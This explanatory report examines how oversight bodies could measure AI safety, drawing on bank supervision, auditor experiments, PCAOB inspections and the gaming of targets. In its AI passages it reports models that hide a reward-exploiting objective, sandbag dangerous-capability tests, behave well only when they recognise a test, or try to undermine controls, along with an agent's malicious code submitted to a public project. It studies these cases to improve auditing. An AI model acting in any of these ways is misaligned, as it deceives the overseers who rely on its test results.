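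The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) is a binding rule from two other federal bank supervisors that took effect on 2 November. Under the rule, a practice is unsafe only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule also sets a uniform standard for findings. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

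About half of Silicon Valley Bank's open supervisory findings concerned computers, data and suppliers, so fewer findings, focused on more serious problems, might have helped. But Hernández de Cos attributes the 2023 bank failures mainly to poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models, at banks that still met their capital requirements. If examiners must wait until such weaknesses threaten material financial harm, they may act too late. Staff also told the Federal Reserve's review that pressure to gather more evidence had slowed them down before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

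The new standards will probably reduce the number of findings whether or not banks become safer, so counts from before and after the change won't be comparable. Comparing how quickly banks fix serious findings, and how many banks later get into trouble, would be more informative.

### Near misses, weighted by what was left

For AI catastrophes, the nearest thing to a bank failure on record is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A simple count of near misses suffers from all the reporting problems of incident counts. An oversight body can reduce these problems by asking how close each event came to disaster:

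weight of a near miss = probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed

Suppose a year brings 20 minor near misses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and one serious near miss with a 1-in-10 chance. Weighting each event by its chance of becoming a disaster gives a total of 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, most of it from the serious event. If better reporting then reveals 20 more minor events, the count almost doubles, from 21 to 41, but the weighted total rises only to 0.14.

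In AISI's own incident in July 2026, one of the last barriers between an agent's malicious code and a public software project was a maintainer who refused to accept the code. Estimating the chance that another maintainer would have accepted it takes judgement, so several people should make the estimate independently, and none of them should work for the organisation that had the near miss. They should also consider whether the barriers could fail together. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same trick defeats both.

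### How hard the safeguards are to break

The strength of a safeguard is the closest AI equivalent to a bank's capital, because it measures how much pressure the system can take. A practical measure is the number of hours a skilled team needs to get past the safeguard. Since testers improve every year, an institute should also keep an old model, with its safeguards unchanged, for comparison.

Suppose a team needs 10 hours to break model A. A year later, with better tools, it needs 5 hours for model A and 15 hours for the new model B. The team is now twice as fast, so model B would have taken it about 30 hours the year before, which makes B's safeguards roughly three times as strong as A's. But attackers also have better tools, so today's protection is 15 hours, only 50% more than the 10 hours of a year ago. Both figures are worth publishing. If the team reaches a 40-hour limit without breaking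 a model, the result should stay in the record as "more than 40 hours".

A model that can do more damage needs stronger safeguards, just as a bank that triples in size needs more capital. An institute should therefore report the strength of a model's safeguards alongside its dangerous capabilities. It should also avoid giving developers the long adjustment periods that Silicon Valley Bank received. The Federal Reserve's scheduled hours of supervision at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly.

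Institutes can also borrow the stress test by assuming that the first safeguard has failed and testing what happens next. For example, testers could switch off a model's filters in a sealed environment, have an agent attempt a forbidden action, and time how long the developer's staff take to notice and stop it. The institute should choose the scenario and the assumptions, because a developer that is doing badly would be tempted to soften them, as the bank's managers did.

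### The clock from warning to correction

An AI oversight body could use a simple measure to track delays like Silicon Valley Bank's 493 days. For each serious flaw, it would record when anyone first noticed the flaw, when the developer learned of it, when the body increased pressure on the developer, and when a retest confirmed the repair. It would then report the share of serious flaws that developers corrected within, say, 30 days. Any flaw still open after 30 days would count as a failure.

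The escalation date is the one a voluntary institute is most likely to leave blank. The institute can't fine a developer or lower a rating that has legal consequences, but it can write to the chief executive, tell a minister or warn other governments. If half of the serious flaws passed their deadline and it took none of these steps, its own inaction is at least part of the problem. If it took all of them and the flaws still weren't fixed, it has good evidence that it needs more power.

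Developers replace models within months, so they might close many findings just by retiring a model. That should count as a correction only if the same attack fails on its successor.

### Forecasts that someone scores

A bank rating is partly a forecast, since banks that examiners rate as weak ought to get into trouble more often. AI institutes could make their forecasts explicit by publishing probabilities in advance and scoring them with the Brier score:

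Brier score = average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Lower scores are better. Suppose an institute gives four events probabilities of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first two happen. Its score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.075. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. A good score on four forecasts could be luck, so the institute would need dozens. They could address questions such as whether a new model will complete a particular cyberattack unaided or whether a developer will repair a flaw by a certain date.

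Scoring forecasts can't show which estimate of the catastrophe's probability is right. If no disaster occurs, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001, a difference too small to identify the better forecaster. A good record on common events is some reason to trust an institute's forecasts of rare ones, but people who accurately predict what next year's models can do may still misjudge the risk of a pandemic.

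A forecast can also score badly because the institute's warning worked. If the institute gives an attack a 90% chance and the warning leads a developer to prevent the attack, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.81, even if the attack was that likely before the developer acted. The institute can avoid this by publishing two forecasts, such as 90% if the developer changes nothing and 5% if it repairs the flaw, and scoring only the one whose condition is met. The difference between the two forecasts is the institute's estimate of its own effect. Nobody can check that estimate in a single case, because only one of the conditions occurs.

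### If precursors don't predict the disaster

All these measures could improve while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same or grew. Bank supervisors have learned from thousands of past failures that weak capital is dangerous, yet the core deposit ratio still misled them about Silicon Valley Bank. AI oversight bodies have no past catastrophes to learn from. The first one might happen in a way that nobody was testing for, or come from a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Good scores might even encourage developers to release riskier models.

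The best precursors to measure are steps that a disaster requires, because their usefulness doesn't depend on a statistical link to disasters. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a model gives dangerous help (a 20% chance), the attacker can use it (5%) and nobody intervenes in time (10%). The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of dangerous help halves the overall chance, even if no such attack has ever happened. This holds only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere and the other two chances don't rise in response, but an institute can investigate both conditions.

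Oversight bodies can also test whether precursors, such as weak safeguards, predict smaller harms. If models with weak safeguards don't turn up more often in ordinary fraud and hacking cases, after adjusting for how many people use them, there is less reason to think that safeguard strength would matter in a catastrophe. The relationship might still be different for the largest harms, because their perpetrators could be more skilled and patient than ordinary criminals.

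Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If testers break a safeguard in an hour, it is definitely weak, but if it survives 40 hours, other testers or methods might still break it. Precursors are therefore much stronger evidence that a system isn't safe enough than that it is. They provide no evidence about routes to harm that nobody has thought of, so an institute should spend part of its budget looking for new ones.

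## Judging the auditors

Testers and auditors also need checking, because the measures described so far mostly rely on testers' own reports of what they found. A safeguard may survive 40 hours of attack only because the team attacking it was weak, and an auditor may report no problems at a developer because it wants to keep the client.

An audit's accuracy and its effect on the audited company's safety are separate questions. An accurate report doesn't improve safety if nobody acts on it, and a sloppy audit may do some good if the company fixes problems before the auditor arrives. Measuring accuracy requires checking the same thing again more carefully, while measuring the effect on safety requires comparing audited companies with similar ones that had no audit or a different kind of audit.

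### False assurance, false alarms and agreement

Suppose an auditor examines 100 safeguards, of which 20 are faulty.

| | Auditor passes it | Auditor flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty safeguards | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound safeguards | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

False assurance means passing something faulty. This auditor passes 6 of the 20 faulty safeguards, a false assurance rate of 30%. A false alarm means flagging something sound, and the auditor flags 8 of the 80 sound safeguards, a rate of 10%. Overall, the auditor is right about 86 of the 100 safeguards, compared with 80 for someone who passed them all without checking.

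People who see only the verdicts need to know what share of the passes are wrong. Here it is 6 out of 78, or about 8%. At a careless developer with 60 faulty safeguards, the same auditor, working with the same skill, would pass 18 faulty ones and 36 sound ones, so a third of the passes would be wrong.

Agreement is the share of cases on which two auditors reach the same verdict. Some of it is due to chance, which statisticians remove with a measure called kappa:

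kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two auditors review the same 100 safeguards, each passes 78, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 66, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.7. Low agreement proves that at least one auditor is often wrong, but high agreement doesn't prove that both are usually right, because they may share a blind spot or a reason to be lenient.

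### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on both accuracy and safety comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. They worked with the same regulator as in their experiment on extra inspections, which ran at the same time.

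Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose their certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

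The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

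Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The auditors' reports could then be compared with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | About 67% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | About 61.5% |
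| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | About 5.4 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The false assurance rate, meaning the share of readings over the limit that auditors passed, was roughly 65% under the ordinary system (28.8 out of 44.3) and about 14% under the reform (5.4 out of 38.5). These rates are approximate because any readings that auditors wrongly failed would offset some that they wrongly passed.

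Under the ordinary system, auditors misreported particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. They put 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks put 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading would look compliant without attracting attention. These auditors would still have seemed reliable if judged by how often they agreed with each other. Two people who invented readings at random, each putting 93% of plants within the limit, would agree on whether a plant complied about 87% of the time.

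Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution where the reform applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

About six months after the last audit, a separate survey also found that pollution at plants under the reform was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. It had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. More honest reports might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

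The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors still have a reason to be known for leniency if plants choose them, even with back-checks, and bribes can undermine a higher fee if there are no back-checks. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a typical year. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

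### Inspecting the accountants

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the work of accounting firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Every year, the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, concentrate on the parts most likely to contain errors, read the working papers and question the staff. They record a serious deficiency if the firm signed off on the accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion.

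The inspectors judge whether the auditor had good grounds for the opinion, and mostly don't redo the audit to see if the opinion was right. A deficient audit therefore doesn't always mean false assurance, because the company's accounts may have been correct anyway.

The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. These figures don't reliably show whether auditing got worse and then better, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only a minority at random. Suppose 50% of risky audits and 10% of ordinary ones are deficient. If inspectors examine 60 risky and 40 ordinary audits, they find a deficiency rate of 34%. If they examine 80 risky and 20 ordinary ones the next year, the rate rises to 42%, although no auditor has changed. The mix of firms also varies from year to year, because inspectors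 rotate among the smaller ones. A separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would measure the trend better, though with more noise.

Comparison groups have given researchers better evidence of the inspections' effect. Some foreign governments kept American inspectors out, even though companies in their countries sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in those countries with auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go bust and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. But countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and a warning about a client isn't always correct.

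*Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) comes closer to measuring false assurance. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm became more likely to give an adverse opinion to clients whose accounts contained errors. It also charged higher fees, which suggests it did more work. Neither study relies on the headline deficiency rate, and both support the view that inspections improved audits.

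In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't become law. The board's chair stepped down that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC appointed a new chair and several new members in early 2026. New leaders may choose different audits to inspect or use a different threshold for a deficiency, which would make deficiency rates from before and after the change even harder to compare.

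### Planting flaws to see who finds them

Researchers can test auditors of AI models by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking the auditors to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's internal files and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

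The experiment suggests that access matters a great deal, but a test of four teams on one flaw is too small to establish a detection rate. Even if teams with full access succeeded only half the time, all three would succeed one time in eight. Automated auditors can make many more attempts. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on the same problem in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can find.

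AISI and its partners ran a test that also included honest models. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on tests of dangerous abilities. A second team could not reliably tell these from the models that were simply weak. Training a model briefly on correct answers brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which led to false alarms. A test without honest models would have missed these false alarms and made the method look better than it was.

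An oversight body could give every auditor such a test before relying on them. Suppose an auditor receives 20 models, 10 of them with planted flaws, finds 7 of the flaws and wrongly flags 2 of the sound models. The false assurance rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 20%, but with only 10 flaws the margin of error on the false assurance rate is about 28 percentage points. The body would have to pool results from many tests to rank auditors. It would also need new flaws for each test, including some that resemble failures seen in real models, because auditors could otherwise learn to recognise the artificial ones.

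Planted flaws mainly test skill. An auditor who knows that someone will check their findings has good reason to report what they find, so the test can't show whether they would be as frank about a developer whose goodwill they need. Gujarat's auditors would probably have done well on such a test. To measure honesty, someone has to back-check ordinary audits without telling the auditor which ones.

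### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system in which private auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. A verdict would lapse automatically when something it depended on changed, such as the model.

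The proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the first level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, its near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

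An assurance level describes how thoroughly an auditor was able to investigate, not how accurate the auditor's conclusions are. Two auditors working at the second level might have false assurance rates of 10% and 50%. Planted-flaw tests at each level could measure how much additional access improves accuracy.

Other parts of the proposal would help fill the gap. It asks companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits and to publish the results. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Given the PCAOB's record, such a body should choose some of the audits it inspects at random from the start and report their results separately. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations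 would gain from a larger market for audits, but they would also be among the first to face the inspections.

The proposal calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It doesn't choose a particular payment method. Gujarat's combination of a central fund and random assignment is an obvious candidate, although few organisations can yet audit a frontier developer.

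### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Both leading American developers have since let some evaluators work inside their companies.

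Evaluators of Anthropic gained a stronger position over the autumn. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for ten working days and relied mostly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. It assesses how Anthropic's August risk report dealt with misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

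Then on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified.

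OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.

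Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, so the public won't see findings about the stage of development that worries Apollo most, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

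Critics told NPR that all this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

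| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What an outsider can measure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic could edit the summary | Whether METR was willing to approve the text |
| METR's October review | Anthropic had a veto and could redact anything | Whether METR accepted Anthropic's reasoning |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | No veto, and redactions only in set categories | How often METR disagrees with Anthropic, and how often it objects to a redaction |
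| Apollo inside OpenAI | Apollo can disclose the limits of its work | How much of its planned work the limits prevented |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | The share of access requests that OpenAI granted, and results for released models |

Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is especially useful because if OpenAI grants nine of ten requests and refuses the most important one, readers will at least see which one it refused.

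No outsider can calculate a false assurance rate from any of these arrangements, because nobody repeats the assessor's work. Agreement between assessors is also hard to measure at OpenAI, which gave them different subjects. Two assessors would have to examine the same model for the same problem, without seeing each other's results, before anyone could compare their verdicts or use the overlap in their findings to estimate what both had missed.

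Payment is less of a problem in AI auditing than it was in Gujarat. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR takes none for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers supply access and computing. But developers still choose who assesses them and can decline to invite a critic back. Gujarat's reform made several changes at once, so its results can't show how much it helps to remove the fee while developers still choose their assessors.

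### One assessment checked by another

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a well-placed checker can add. The disputed part of the report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for this. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

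In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the company's speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version, which METR could also read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

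In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. A tally of reports that METR "approved" would omit this disagreement about whether the warning should have been triggered.

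The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to settle who was right. METR's main estimate for the period after October 2025, also reported by Brinsa, was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. But METR did establish that Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private. An evaluator with access to both versions could record such differences for every report, and outsiders could track the number from year to year.

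A few days before the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. That wording implies that Anthropic did not think it had crossed the threshold in July or since.

METR has challenged Anthropic before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Repeated public disagreement is some evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, though METR could be independent and still wrong.

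Outsiders have little way to find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say which redactions affected its conclusions but couldn't show readers the redacted material. The two November documents also draw on the same confidential data, so they aren't independent checks. Cotra thinks the threshold had been crossed, but she works at METR and had not seen the unredacted report.

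A second evaluator could back-check METR's figure without publishing any secrets. The evaluator would read the unredacted evidence, estimate the speed-up before seeing METR's figure, and then publish the estimate next to it. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the two figures about how Anthropic trains its models, but if the figures were far apart, such as 1.9 and 1.2, readers would know that the evidence supports more than one reading.

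## When the measure becomes the target

Even a figure that a second evaluator has found accurate can mislead if people have changed their behavior to improve it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied Britain's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them to control people, because those people respond.

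### Gaming, mistakes and useful focus

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) define gaming as meeting a target without serving its purpose, or letting performance decline where no target applies. They studied England's National Health Service in the early 2000s, when the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. Managers of badly rated services risked losing their jobs.

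Some of the response was useful, because people concentrated on a target and improved what it was meant to improve. By March 2003, England reported almost no patients waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The figures were 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Other figures were wrong by mistake. Auditors who spot-checked 41 health service organisations found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

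Gaming was also common. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of a threshold, while gamed results cluster on the favourable side. The ambulance data had a spike at eight minutes, where a smooth decline would be normal. An overseer can look for such a spike without proving anyone's motive.

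### Tax collectors with quotas

In the 1990s the IRS ranked its 33 district offices, partly by how much money they collected. Congress had banned the agency in 1988 from judging individual collection staff by their enforcement results, but the manager of a low-ranked district still had a reason to press staff to collect more. At Senate hearings in September 1997 and the following spring, employees testified that managers had pushed them to seize property to improve the statistics. GAO later found little support for some of the most dramatic stories from the hearings, but the IRS's own auditors confirmed that managers were misusing enforcement figures.

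The Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 extended the ban to all employees. The agency may not use records of enforcement results to evaluate employees or to set or suggest production quotas. Supervisors must certify every quarter whether they have complied. The act also made fair treatment of taxpayers one of the standards for evaluating employees.

Enforcement then fell sharply. Seizures of property dropped from about 10,000 in the 1997 financial year to 161 in 1999, and levies, which take money from wages and bank accounts, dropped from about 3.7 million to 500,000. The ban on quotas can't be the whole explanation, because the same law made seizures harder to approve and let the agency dismiss staff for certain kinds of misconduct, so many employees feared losing their jobs over a complaint. Seizures never recovered, but levies were back at their 1997 level by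 2007 with the ban still in force, so the agency could evidently enforce tax law without quotas.

Congress had taken away a bad measure when there was no good one to replace it. The collapse came during the long gap in the agency's random audits, so nobody knows whether people cheated more in the meantime.

### Cleaner air one day in six

People under oversight can also game a measure by improving only where or when someone is watching. The EPA uses monitors on the ground to decide whether a county's air is clean enough. Many ran only one day in six, on a schedule the agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate the particles in the air on all six days of the cycle, around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

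Average pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. Nothing in the weather follows a six-day cycle, so the average should have been the same every day. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, but there was no gap when the air had been well within the limit.

Several checks point to the calendar as the cause. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. After monitors closed at 490 sites, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

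Local governments probably contributed to the gap. Many issue air quality warnings that ask people to drive less, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so most of the gap must have other causes. Counties with many wood product factories, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production between days, were more likely to have large gaps.

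A small gap can matter a lot near a limit. If a county's air averages 15.5 micrograms of fine particles on unmonitored days and is 7% cleaner on monitored ones, the monitor records about 14.4, and the county passes a limit of 15.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered a later period, 2014 to 2020, and its results differed from Zou's. Pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off and 4% higher when daily monitors were off, whereas Zou had found no significant gap for either schedule. The result for monitors that run one day in six was inconclusive. The inspector general's comparison included days when a monitor was off for maintenance, and its pollution estimates were based partly on the monitors' own readings. Zou's comparison is better evidence of cause because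 it relies on a fixed calendar. The inspector general found no proof of bad intent at any site, but at 31 sites the gap was large enough to turn a pass into a fail.

Operators may also switch off pollution monitors when they expect high readings. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

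### A score the agency sets for itself

An oversight body can also choose measures it can easily meet, as the EPA's enforcement office did before its 2005 audit. OSHA's area offices had goals for the number of inspections, according to Safety News Alert. A week-long inspection of a chemical plant counted the same as a morning at a building site. In an internal memo, *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, Kapust (2019) acknowledged that counting inspections "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections".

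In 2015 OSHA began to weight inspections. A routine one earned one unit, an inspection after a death earned three, and a case with a fine of $100,000 or more earned eight, according to a list from the law firm Haynes Boone. The basic formula compared each kind of inspection with the average:

units = (days it takes ÷ 36 + hours of work ÷ 27.8) ÷ 2

A kind of inspection that took 72 days and 83.4 hours would therefore earn (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 units. This weighting made the count fairer to offices that took on hard cases, but there is little sign that it changed what the offices did. The share of inspections earning extra units fell from 13.8% in 2016 to 11.8% in 2018, though without figures from before 2015, nobody can rule out an earlier rise.

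OSHA acknowledged in a white paper (2019) that the formula also rewarded effort whether or not it made anyone safer. The agency therefore multiplied the units by a second factor based on its priorities. Dividing the new points by the old measure of effort shows how much an office now gains per unit of effort from each kind of work.

| Kind of inspection | Effort (average = 1) | Points | Points per unit of effort |
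|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and other "significant" cases | 5.5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| After a death or catastrophe, and at chemical plants | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Planned checks for falls, electrocution and other leading causes of death | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Other priority hazards, such as heat and combustible dust | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An OSHA office that needs points has an incentive to do planned inspections for fall hazards, which take half the average effort and earn three times the basic score. Falls kill many workers, so this may be the right priority. But an office can again raise its score fastest by avoiding its most complicated cases, the problem OSHA set out to solve.

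The new weights would also have raised OSHA's 2018 score by 58%, from 38,760 to 61,197, for the same 32,023 inspections. OSHA published both totals and planned to run the two systems side by side, so it didn't mislead anyone. An agency that published only the new score could have announced a record year. Neither system counts injuries, so even if the weights stayed the same, a higher score would only show more activity.

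### What is known about the remedies

Unannounced checks have the best evidence behind them. Surprise visits were part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, although the reform also changed how auditors were paid and chosen. The timing of inspections can matter even when nobody is cheating. Metzenbaum describes a local Coast Guard office that found that most oil spills happened at night, while it inspected only by day. Spills fell after the office rescheduled its inspections.

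Random timing is harder to arrange for air monitors, because technicians have to collect the filters by hand and a secret calendar could leak to local governments. An alternative is to monitor more often. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, roughly twice the $21,000 cost of running it one day in six. In 2025 the EPA agreed to restrict access to its calendar and to screen monitors against independent data. If the restriction works, satellites should show the gap closing.

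Another remedy is to keep some measures out of targets. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths, run on the historical data, would have flagged him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known about the check, he would probably have kept his numbers below the threshold. The disadvantage of keeping a measure secret is that the public can't use it to hold an agency to account. Dropping a target can also leave some of the pressure in place, as it did when the IRS stopped scoring individual collectors but went on ranking their offices.

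Measures can be paired so that gaming one worsens the other. The eye hospital could not have hidden its delays if it had reported waits for follow-up appointments alongside waits for new ones. An AI institute could report the number of flaws it finds alongside the share that an independent tester rates as serious, so that adding trivial flaws would raise the first figure but lower the second. The National Audit Office also recommends using several indicators together. However, the support for pairing is mostly reasoning rather than evidence, and pairing does not prevent the neglect of important work that neither measure covers.

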